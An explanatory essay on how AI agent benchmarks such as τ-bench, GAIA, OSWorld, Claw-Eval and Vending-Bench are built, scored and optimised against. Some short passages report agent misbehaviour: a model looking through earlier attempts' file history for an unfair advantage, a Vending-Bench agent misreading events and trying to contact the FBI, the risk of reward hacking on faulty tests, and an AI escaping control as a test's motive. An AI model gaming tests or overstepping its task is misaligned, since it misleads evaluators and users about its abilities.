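# How AI agent methods, benchmarks and applications drive one another and shape capability measurement

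## What are AI agents, and how are they tested?

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a database query, and uses the result to choose its next step. It repeats this until it finishes the job or runs out of time. Companies sell agents that write software, deal with customers and help with research. To find out what an agent can do, developers and outside researchers test it on a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment to work in, a way to grade each attempt and a rule for turning the grades into a score.

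Agents and benchmarks appear to shape each other. People write new benchmarks when new kinds of agent arrive, and developers use those benchmarks to improve the next agents. If that is right, agents' scores at any given date depend partly on which benchmarks existed and how long developers had been using them.

### A model and its scaffold

A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot look up or cancel a reservation. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, carries out these actions. The scaffold also supplies the tools, instructions and memory, and calls the model in a loop.

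At Sierra, a company that deploys customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a test of such agents. In one of its airline examples, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. With some details filled in, the exchange might begin with the scaffold combining the airline's policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message into one text for the model. The model can then reply to the customer or call a tool. It needs the booking details first, so it writes a command containing the tool name `get_reservation_details` and the reservation number. The scaffold recognises the command, runs it against the airline's database and adds the booking record to the end of the conversation.

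That is one turn of the loop. On the next turn, the model reads the whole text again, with the record at the bottom. The record shows a basic economy ticket, and the policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights. So the model tells the customer it can't make the change and offers to cancel the ticket and book another. If the customer agrees, the model takes more turns to search for flights, cancel the ticket and make the new booking.

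The tools catch some mistakes. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, the booking tool returns an error. But nothing stops the agent from charging for the wrong number of bags. The baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin, and the designers left the agent to work it out.

### The four parts of an agent benchmark

Older tests of language models looked like school exams. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) explains that the model doesn't have to write an answer, because the tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on. Such a test needs only questions and an answer key, whereas an agent benchmark needs tasks, an environment, a grader and a scoring rule, each of which can be flawed.

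Each task in τ-bench has one correct result. In one task, a customer wants to fly from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m., in economy, with three bags and no insurance. She would like to pay with two travel certificates, or with the larger one and a credit card if the airline accepts only one. The correct result is a particular one-stop booking, with $250 on the certificate and $5 on the card. To make the retail tasks this definite, Yao and colleagues ran each one more than 40 times with an early model, then checked for errors and ambiguities in those it rarely or never solved.

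The environment is the small world in which the agent acts. For the airline tasks, it contains 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. It also includes the customer, played by a second language model whose instructions the agent never sees. Testers have to reset all of this before each attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by looking through the file history from earlier attempts.

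The grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. In τ-bench it is a program that compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer certain required facts. An agent that announces a booking without making it fails, because the database contains no reservation. This method is inexpensive and objective, but it can pass a bad attempt or reject a good one. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the policy by returning a customer's goods without asking for confirmation and still pass. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench after finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. For coding tasks the grader usually runs software tests, as in SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real bug reports and feature requests. For a research report, where no program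 can check the answer, testers use human experts or another language model with a list of criteria.

The last component is the scoring rule, which in its simplest form gives each attempt a one or a zero and averages the results. Some benchmarks give partial credit, so an agent that verifies the customer and finds the problem but gets the refund wrong scores higher than an agent that fails at the first step.

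An exam question gives every model the same input and requires one response, whereas an agent makes dozens of decisions, each of which changes the input it receives next. An early mistake can therefore undermine every later step. NAAIMES (2026) excludes agent evaluations from its guidance on automated testing because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which the agent works.

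### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The same agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because language models choose their words partly at random. Testers therefore run each task several times, and there are two common ways to add up the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent with a 70% chance on each independent attempt, the two measures come apart quickly:

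| Attempts | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 24% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 6% |

Which column matters depends on the use. The first is more useful to a programmer who can run the software tests on four candidate fixes and keep the one that works. An airline needs the second, because one botched booking harms a customer even if the other three go well. The choice of measure can change the reported score considerably. In *T1-Bench* (2026), another test of agents in customer-facing domains, the best model scored 61% by pass@k and 41% by pass^k.

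The table assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent, but in real results difficulty varies between tasks. Suppose one agent has a 70% chance of solving each of ten tasks, while another always solves seven and never solves the other three. Both average 70%, but over four attempts the first agent's pass^4 is 24% and the second's is still 70%. The second is much easier to work with because users can learn which three tasks not to give it.

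In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was the leading model on Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a banking test in the same family. It passed 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four of four attempts. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the model must have been reliable on a good share of the tasks and weak on most of the rest.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turn this into a separate measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task repeatedly, take the success rate $p$ and compute $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails and 0 for a task it passes half the time. A task with a 70% success rate scores only 0.16. The average over all tasks is part of a broader reliability score that also covers factors such as how the agent handles rephrased instructions and how well its stated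 confidence matches its results. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that on a different test, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. But they compared only five agents, which passed 93% of attempts on average. An agent that nearly always passes has little room to be inconsistent, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

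### Whose score is it?

An agent's benchmark result depends on its scaffold as well as its model, so it can be misleading to attribute the result to the model alone, as people tend to do with models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Nadgir and colleagues show this with their benchmark, CORE-Bench, which gives an agent the code and data from a published paper and has it rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. They ran the same models in different scaffolds on 39 tasks.

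GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, but only 51.3% at the same reasoning setting in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built on open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code, so CORE-Agent is not simply a bad scaffold. Opus leads by almost 50 points when both models run in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 leads by a single task when each runs in its maker's scaffold.

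The logs give some idea of why, since they show that the scaffold changed how the model approached the work. GPT-5.4 read an answer off a picture of a chart in 1% of runs in Codex CLI, compared with 56% in CORE-Agent. Reading the chart worked well after a clean run of the original code, but succeeded only about half the time as a fallback when the code wouldn't run.

The description should also include the budget, which can be money, time or a limit on steps. In one CORE-Bench run, Opus 4.6 diagnosed and repaired an obscure software fault and computed the right answer, but the attempt counted as a failure because the 45-minute limit expired before the system collected the answer. A score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget.

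Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle test within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computing, according to the test's creator, François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Poor elicitation and mistakes in the test both make a model look weaker than it is. Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench after an Anthropic researcher moved it to a less restrictive scaffold and fixed several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had more decimal places. Those figures don't separate the effect of the new scaffold from that of the fixes.

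Contamination has the opposite effect. A model that was trained on a benchmark's tasks or answers may reproduce memorised answers instead of solving the tasks. El Filali and Bedar give the example of GPT-4, which had memorised the marker string that the makers of the BIG-bench test put in its files to keep them out of training data.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. τ-bench is supposed to measure rule-following, among other things, but when Yao and colleagues took the policy document away from GPT-4o, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Common sense was evidently enough for most of the retail tasks it solved. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so those tasks come much closer to testing rule-following.

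Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest score a benchmark can validly record. On the banking test, Sierra puts it at about 63 points, the gap between GPT-5.5's 37.4% and a perfect 100%. That calculation assumes every task is sound, which is risky. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions with the policy. An agent that did everything right could be sure of passing only the other 26, or 52%. A score well above that would be a reason to check the grader.

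### The cycle in outline

With these terms in hand, the proposed relation between agents and their tests comes down to four steps:

1. A new method or product appears that existing tests do not cover.
2. Someone builds a test for it.
3. Developers optimise their agents against the test.
4. The test loses headroom, and someone starts on a harder one.

The τ-bench family fits this outline well. Its authors wrote the first version in 2024 because existing tests gave the agent all the information at the start and left out the customer. GPT-4o, the best model they tried, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline ones. By spring 2026 leading models were routinely passing 80% on both. Sierra had by then added the banking test, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and the best score on it rose from 25.5% to 37.4% in about two months. The company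 has since released Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench*| 

to test whether models can build such agents themselves.

Each link in the outline still needs its own evidence, and a rising score is weak evidence for the third. Models improved at many things between 2024 and 2026, and they might have passed 80% on τ-bench even if no developer had looked at it. The test also changed. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the company corrected wrong answers and ambiguities in the older tasks, drawing on an audit by Amazon and on fixes from Anthropic and others. Such repairs can raise scores without any change in the agents. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what developers trained and tuned their agents on, and whether the gains carry over to unpublished tasks.

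## How have new methods and products led to new tests?

The best-known early tests of language models were exams. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, consisted of short reading exercises, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models beat the human score within a year. They did the same on SuperGLUE, a harder set from 2019, within a couple of years, according to *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023).

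Researchers then turned from reading to knowledge. MMLU has more than 15,000 questions across 57 subjects, and people without specialist training answer about a third of them correctly. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the estimated 89.8% for experts, though contamination may have helped. El Filali and Bedar now call the test effectively solved. MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, which lowers the expected score for blind guessing from 25% to about 10%. It also added more questions that need reasoning, but still covered much the same subjects. Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, went further by using questions that specialists wrote to defeat the models of the day.

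Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on that exam at its release in mid-2026, the highest score recorded by then, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The model refused to answer 9% of the questions, and would have scored about 58% if it had done as well on those as on the rest. Refusals lowered the score far more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

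Researchers replaced each exam with a harder one because models scored highly on it, but they began building shops, desktops and airline databases for models to work in because of a new way of using models.

### From answering to acting

Before 2022, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Some had models think through a problem in writing, and others had them choose actions. *ReAct* (2022) combined the two by letting an agent either write a thought or take an action, such as searching or opening a page, at each step. Writing a thought changes nothing in the outside world, but the model reads it on its next turn, so a note that it still needs a date can guide the next search. The method was also easy to use, since people only had to write down their own thoughts alongside their actions as examples for the model.

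The original explanation for why ReAct worked may have been wrong. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on problems such as those in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. It attributed the gains to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the problem the model had to solve, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could worsen the results.

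ReAct's loop of thinking, acting and reading the result became the usual design for an agent. Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, who helped write ReAct, later co-wrote both the SWE-bench coding test and τ-bench.

### Websites, questions and desktops

Earlier web tests used toy sites or saved pages, so an agent could reach only what researchers had stored in advance. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, July 2023) replaced these with working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. The team ran the copies themselves because live sites change and often block bots. They chose which kinds of site to include by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories.

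In one of the 812 tasks, the agent has to plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums and add it to a file in a code repository. It must find the museums in a copy of Wikipedia, look up their locations on a map and work out a good order. A program then checks whether the file contains the route. For tasks that end in a written answer, the grader looks for an exact match or certain required words, or has GPT-4 judge whether the answer means the same as the correct one. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

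GAIA, from November 2023, also tests web browsing, but on the live web and with many other tools. Two early products formed its immediate background: ChatGPT plugins, which gave GPT-4 access to outside services, and AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it choose its own tools. One of GAIA's authors worked for AutoGPT.

The 466 questions are meant to be simple for people but tedious. For an easy one, the assistant has to find how many patients enrolled in a 2018 acne trial, as listed on a US government website. A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant has to identify the smaller figure, find which group of astronauts he belonged to, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space, in minutes. Each question has one short answer, so a program can grade responses by matching text.

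People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking from 6 minutes on the simplest to 17 on the hardest. GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly, with no more than 30% on the easiest level and none on the hardest, although the same model was close to expert level on MMLU. AutoGPT did worse than GPT-4 alone on the middle level, so adding a loop and tools wasn't enough to make a good assistant.

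The 15% is only a rough figure. Mialon and colleagues had to pick the plugins for each question by hand, using their best guess about which ones it needed. Plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store, and OpenAI withdrew its browsing tool for a time because people might use it to get around paywalls, so nobody could repeat the test exactly.

Later systems scored higher on GAIA. In October 2024, *Long Term Memory* reported 46.06% on the public part of the test for a team of agents built on GPT-4o and o1-preview. A year later, the best entry in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran Claude Opus 4, scored 64.8% on the same part. In May 2026, Hao, Wang and colleagues still used GAIA in *Evolve as a Team* as one of six challenging tests, after excluding others they considered saturated.

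Models that can read images as well as text led to a third test from this period, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Such models can look at a screenshot and decide where to click, so in principle they can use any program a person can. *OSWorld* gives agents a real Ubuntu desktop with a browser, office software, an image editor and other programs. The agent receives a screenshot and replies with a command such as a click at a given pixel.

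One of the 369 tasks is to remove Amazon's cookies from the browser. A script then retrieves the browser's cookie data from the virtual machine and checks that Amazon's cookies are gone. Each task needs its own check, and Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions. The best model completed 12.24% of tasks, while people completed 72.36%. On tasks that involved several programs, the best model score was 6.57%. Models clicked in the wrong place, repeated themselves and couldn't handle unexpected windows.

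### Customers, research and the command line

τ-bench came directly from an application. Yao and colleagues built it around what a customer-service agent must do before a company can deploy it: get information out of a customer, obey company rules and do so consistently. But they didn't choose airlines and retail for their commercial importance alone. It was also fairly easy to invent realistic data for these two businesses and to write their rules from common sense. Yao and colleagues suggested medicine, tax and law for more capable agents later on.

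The next version added 114 telecom support tasks in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes them, the customer also has tools. To repair a phone connection, for instance, the agent may need the customer to check or change something on the handset, so it has to explain what to do and respond to what the customer reports. Further versions are needed because these agents are also used in other countries. *J-tau* (2026) provides a Japanese one because an earlier extension to five languages relied mainly on machine translation, which made the conversations unnatural. It also finds that τ-bench still contains some unsolvable tasks after its repairs.

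In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web at length and writes a report. Two months later the company released BrowseComp, which tests only the searching because reports are hard to grade. Each of its 1,266 questions has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check.

BrowseComp's makers also used the product to choose questions. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), they confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research could not solve the questions. Those systems therefore score low by design. A later system could score much higher because it searches better in general, or only because it doesn't share their particular weaknesses.

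Terminal-Bench, first released in May 2025, tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer. *TerminalWorld* (2026) shows how this kind of test grew with the agents. NL2Bash (2018) had models translate a sentence into a shell command, and InterCode (2023) let a model run a command and see the result. Then products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI began to carry out whole jobs, and *TerminalWorld* cites the rapid spread of such agents as the reason new tests are needed.

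A Terminal-Bench task might be to compile a program, train a model or repair a broken system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 has a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, software tests that check the outcome and a sample solution that shows the task is possible. People wrote and checked the tasks by hand, which gives some protection against impossible ones, but *TerminalWorld* argues that tasks in tests of this kind often differ from what developers do every day.

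CodingFleet, a company that offers access to coding models, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on version 2.1 in June 2026, compared with 83.4% for GPT-5.5. These figures are hard to compare with others for the same models. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks (58%) from version 2.0 using the benchmark's own plain scaffold. With so few tasks, chance could move that result by about 15 points either way. The gap between the two GPT-5.5 scores is about 25 points, so the scaffold, the settings or the changes between versions probably account for some of it.

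### Taking tasks from what users install

The clearest example of a product leading to new tests is OpenClaw, an open-source harness that lets a model work across a user's files and applications. By the end of April 2026, researchers and companies had built at least seven benchmarks for it or for agents like it. One of these benchmarks is part of *ClawGym* (2026), which also trains such agents. *ClawGym* kept 200 tasks for the benchmark after removing those that were too hard or unstable for a strong agent and those that were already easy for a smaller one.

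Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, wrote 300 tasks in which agents coordinate online services, interpret documents and videos, or question a client before giving professional advice. An agent with access to someone's accounts can do harm while finishing its job, and the scoring rule takes account of this:

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha \cdot s_{\text{completion}} + \beta \cdot s_{\text{robustness}})$$

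Completion measures how much of the job the agent did, and robustness measures how often it recovered when a service failed. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. The safety score multiplies the rest of the formula, so if an agent takes a forbidden action, $s_{\text{safety}}$ is 0 and the whole attempt scores 0.

Ye and colleagues found that enforcing this takes a strict program. A language model judge that read the full transcripts and the grading code missed 12 of the 27 safety violations the program detected. It missed the same 12 when they added the services' own logs.

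Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the service and consultation tasks, passing 70.4% of them on all three attempts. No model passed more than 25.7% of the tasks with images, video and visual design on all three attempts. Ye and colleagues also made services fail at random. When 60% of calls failed or stalled, Opus 4.6 still passed 56.5% of the service tasks every time, down from 70.8%.

People chose the tasks in Claw-Eval, but *Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tried to base the selection on user demand. It started with the 500 most popular "skills" on ClawHub, where OpenClaw users download these add-ons for particular jobs. It grouped skills that serve the same purpose into patterns, and patterns into families such as sales or document work. It then weighted each family by its share of the total popularity of all patterns.

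If document work made up 15% of the total popularity, about 15% of the first task ideas would involve documents. Li and colleagues turned the ideas into working tasks, kept 157 after trial runs and published 105.

One task is to reconcile an online shop's monthly records, which the agent must gather from more than one source. The grader checks whether the agent consulted the right records, got the figures right and made the required changes. If a task also calls for good writing or organisation, GPT-5.4 judges that part, even though it is one of the models being tested. An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.80.

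Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 66.7%. Every model passed at least 72% of the tasks that involved repairing files and software on a single computer, but none passed more than 60% of those that involved business services. The average on the human-resources tasks was 6.8%. If downloads reflect what people want from these agents, a test of command-line work alone would make them look much more useful than they are.

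Downloads may not reflect demand well, because they don't show how often someone uses a skill or how much the work is worth. Li and colleagues don't claim that they do. The later stages also weaken the link with demand, because they removed tasks that every trial model passed or every trial model failed. A popular job that all agents handle well would therefore disappear from the test, so the 66.7% isn't the share of users' work that Opus 4.6 can do.

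Task selection also affects the ranking. Li and colleagues ranked some of the trial models beforehand, then chose the set of tasks whose results agreed with this ranking most often. The test is bound to favour the models they ranked highest, so its ranking is weak evidence that those models are better.

It is also unclear how much room for improvement remains. None of the 13 models passed 27 of the tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 70 of the other 78, or 90%, so most of the tasks it failed are ones that no model passed. Some of these may be very hard and others may have faulty graders, and readers can't tell which from the scores until a model or a person passes them.

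### Testing for abilities that cause concern

Fear of what agents might become able to do has prompted some tests more than any method or product has. AI companies have safety policies that require stronger precautions once a model reaches certain abilities, and one such ability is doing AI research without help. To follow such a policy, a company needs a way to measure the ability. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built one at OpenAI, *MLE-bench*, and pointed to its use in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

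MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model from a set of data. In one competition, the agent has to predict how quickly the molecules in mRNA vaccines break down. It gets the data, 24 hours, and a computer with one graphics processor. The grader compares the agent's predictions with the true values and checks whether its score would have won a medal in the original competition.

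The best agent, o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, earned a medal in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt at each and in 34.1% with eight. AIDE was designed for Kaggle competitions, and GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of the competitions with it but in only 0.8% and 4.4% with two general-purpose scaffolds. A perfect score would be very hard to reach, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

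Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, noted that models could match experts in many fields but hadn't become digital co-workers. They suspected that models lose track of what they're doing over long periods, even on easy work. To test this, they had an agent run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets the prices. Its score is the value of its cash and stock after 2,000 messages. This test also has a safety purpose, because an AI system that escaped human control might need to be able to acquire money.

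Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run finished with $476, less than it had at the start. In its shortest run, it assumed an order had arrived when it hadn't, couldn't stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

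A score in dollars has no fixed maximum, which makes this test harder to saturate than the others. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several successors, in which agents run a supermarket or multiple online stores. Vending-Bench's developers have also extended the simulation to a full year and added a version in which several agents compete.

### Scores since launch

The table lists the ten agent tests by date. Human scores are in brackets, and a dash means that no figure is given.

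| Test | Launch | Main prompt | Best score at launch | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Jul 2023 | Method: agents that reason and act | 14.4% (78.2%) | Corrected version in 2025 |
| GAIA | Nov 2023 | Method: tool use, in early products | 15% (92%) | 64.8% on the public part after 23 months |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | Method: models that read screenshots | 12.2% (72.4%) | Corrected version after 15 months |
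| τ-bench | Jun 2024 | Product: customer-service agents | 61% retail, 35% airline | Over 80% on both after about 22 months |
| MLE-bench | Oct 2024 | Concern: automated AI research | 16.9% | – |
| Vending-Bench | Feb 2025 | Concern: long tasks, acquiring money | $2,218 ($844) | Longer version in 2025; no maximum score |
| BrowseComp | Apr 2025 | Product: research agents | Questions chosen to defeat existing systems | Smaller, cheaper version after 4 months |
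| Terminal-Bench | May 2025 | Product: command-line agents | – | 88.0% on version 2.1 after 13 months |
| Claw-Eval | Apr 2026 | Product: OpenClaw and similar agents | 70.4% on all three attempts | 75.2% on service tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | Apr 2026 | Product: popular OpenClaw skills | 66.7% | New tasks planned every quarter |

If a score above 80% counts as near the ceiling, agents got there within about 22 months on τ-bench and in less than 13 months on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.5 reached 83.4% before Fable 5 came out. Two cases aren't enough to show that agents are approaching the ceiling faster on newer tests. The tasks in both benchmarks were also revised along the way, so later agents didn't take quite the same test as earlier ones.

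Recent tests have also left agents less room to improve. The best agents scored about 15% or less at the launch of WebArena, GAIA and OSWorld, but around two-thirds at the launch of the two Claw tests. This may reflect how capable agents had become by 2026. By then, it was harder to write everyday tasks that most agents fail.

### Which came first?

In the table, the tests prompted by a method all date from before mid-2024, and those prompted by a product all came later. This is consistent with researchers first showing that models could act, companies then turning this into products, and those products creating a need for tests. But these are ten well-known tests, not a random sample. The stated motives also come mostly from the introductions of papers, where researchers have good reason to present their test as meeting a pressing need.

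The evidence that a product led to a new test is stronger when the product played a part in making the test. BrowseComp tried its questions on an early version of Deep Research. Claw-Eval-Live makes the link part of its procedure. If skills for handling invoices became much more popular on ClawHub, the same steps would produce more invoice tasks in the next release. The evidence for Terminal-Bench is weaker and consists mainly of timing and later researchers' accounts.

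Several other tests came before any working product. When WebArena appeared, the best agent failed about six tasks in seven, and no company sold a dependable web agent. Xie and colleagues concluded from OSWorld that models were far from able to serve as computer assistants. Anthropic released the first public version of its computer-use feature in October 2024, six months after OSWorld. There was also no market for AI shopkeepers before Vending-Bench. MLE-bench is a less clear case, because AIDE already existed and could win some medals.

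Applications don't always come before tests. The developers of these earlier tests had uses in mind, but only ones they hoped for or feared. They based their tasks on human work instead, using their own browsing for WebArena, online forums and tutorials for OSWorld, and past competitions for MLE-bench. The OSWorld paper describes the lack of a realistic test as a major obstacle to building computer-using agents. It argues that the test had to come first because developers need somewhere to try out an agent and a way to tell whether it has improved.

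The source of a test's tasks affects what its score can show. Tasks taken from human work may include many that nobody would give to an agent. Tasks taken from a product's users have the opposite bias, because people install add-ons for jobs they already believe an agent can do. A test built from add-on downloads will therefore tend to miss work that agents could do but that nobody has yet thought to give them.

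## How do tests steer the way agents are built?

Developers use benchmarks to improve agents as well as to score them. They run an agent on the tasks, read the transcripts of its failures, then change the scaffold or train the model on similar tasks, and run it again. Prizes and public rankings give them a reason to choose one test over another. This all raises scores, but it's harder to establish how much of the gain carries over to other tasks.

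### Scaffolds fitted to a coding test

In *SWE-agent* (2024), a team at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks from SWE-bench. The model solved 11.0% of the tasks with an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% with commands designed for a language model.

People can skim a long file, but a model that prints one has to carry the whole text into every later turn, so SWE-agent's viewer shows 100 lines at a time and its search command returns a short list of matches. Its editor rejects any change that breaks the code's syntax. When the team changed these features one at a time, the score fell to 15.0% without the syntax check and to 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files. The agent scored 12.0% with a search command that stepped through matches one by one, lower than the 15.7% it scored with no special search command. Three percentage points on this test is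 only nine tasks, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

The team chose these commands partly by watching the model work on SWE-bench's development tasks, so the benchmark shaped the design. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats such commands as a stopgap and proposes redesigning software so that agents can call it directly.

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) got better results on the same tasks by removing the loop. Their program always follows the same steps. The model narrows the fault's location from files to functions to lines, then writes many candidate fixes. The program discards those that fail its tests and picks the most common of the rest. With GPT-4o it eventually solved 32% of the tasks at about $0.70 each, while SWE-agent with the same model solved 18% at about $2.50 each. OpenAI later used Agentless when reporting its own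 models' scores.

A fixed routine works here because every SWE-bench task consists of a problem description, a codebase and tests that check the fix. The same routine would be little use for setting up a server or for serving a customer who changes her mind halfway through. The ranking therefore gave developers little reason in 2024 to prefer the more flexible design.

### When a score becomes a target

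The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that rankings based only on accuracy reward needlessly expensive agents. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, several published agents used elaborate routines to criticise and rewrite their own code. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with simple methods, such as running the model again whenever its program failed the example tests. The elaborate agents were not significantly more accurate than the best simple method, and one cost over 50 times as much.

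Kapoor and colleagues also found agents that were too narrow. STeP, an agent near the top of the WebArena rankings, had rules written for that test's particular websites, such as the URL pattern for user profiles on the discussion forum. Such a rule earns points on WebArena but fails on any site with a different URL pattern. They recommended reporting cost alongside accuracy and keeping some test tasks hidden from developers, chosen to match how general the agent is supposed to be. An agent described as able to use any website, for example, should be tested on sites its builders haven't seen.

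Even under Goodhart's law, some gains on a target benchmark reflect real improvement. An editor that rejects broken code is useful on any programming job, even though its designers were working on SWE-bench. To distinguish such gains from those limited to the target, testers have to compare progress on the target with progress on a similar test that the builders never saw.

### From test task to training environment

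A task with an automatic grader can also train a model. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *SWE-Gym* for this purpose, with 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, none of them among the projects in SWE-bench. The method has five steps:

1. Collect past fixes from public code projects, each with a description of the problem and the tests that came with the fix.
2. Set up a sandbox in which the project runs, and confirm that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it.
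3. Have strong models attempt the tasks.
4. Run the tests and keep only the successful attempts.
5. Train a weaker model to reproduce those attempts step by step.

Training on 491 successful attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. The score reached 32.0% when a second trained model picked the best of several attempts.

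Step 2 takes the most labour because old software is often hard to get running. *SWE-smith* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by setting up each project once and then breaking its code in many ways. Each break that makes an existing test fail becomes a new task. The team made about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, and a model of the same size trained on some of them scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

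Reinforcement learning removes the need for a stronger model to imitate. The model attempts each task several times, the tests grade the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The tests play the same role in training as in a benchmark, so the model can learn to exploit any fault in them.

SWE-Gym's training tasks come from different projects than the test tasks, so memorised answers can't explain its gains. But both sets are Python bug fixes graded by software tests, so the gains could come from better programming, familiarity with this kind of exercise, or both.

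### Models as agent developers

Models can now do some of this development themselves. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models to improve a small agent. Each had 24 hours, four graphics processors and $100 for calls to a stronger "teacher" model. The agent began as an untuned model of 9 billion parameters in a minimal scaffold, and each leading model could rewrite the scaffold, train the small model or do both. The tasks came from five existing tests, including SWE-bench Verified and the telecom part of the τ-bench family.

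The small agent's average score started at 1.1%. GPT-6 Astra raised it to 31.2% and Claude Opus 5 to 24.2%, while the other three reached 8% to 12%. For comparison, a version of the small model that its maker had trained to follow instructions scored 37.4% in a well-designed scaffold.

Most of the gain came from the scaffold. Xiao and colleagues checked the 75 runs for cheating and analysed the 53 submitted systems with no integrity issue. New scaffolds raised their average from 1.2% to 16.9%, and training added another 4.9 points. GPT-6 Astra tried training in all six of its runs on the two coding tests, but each time it found that the trained model did worse than the original, so it submitted the original. None of the five used reinforcement learning, so these results don't show what it could have added.

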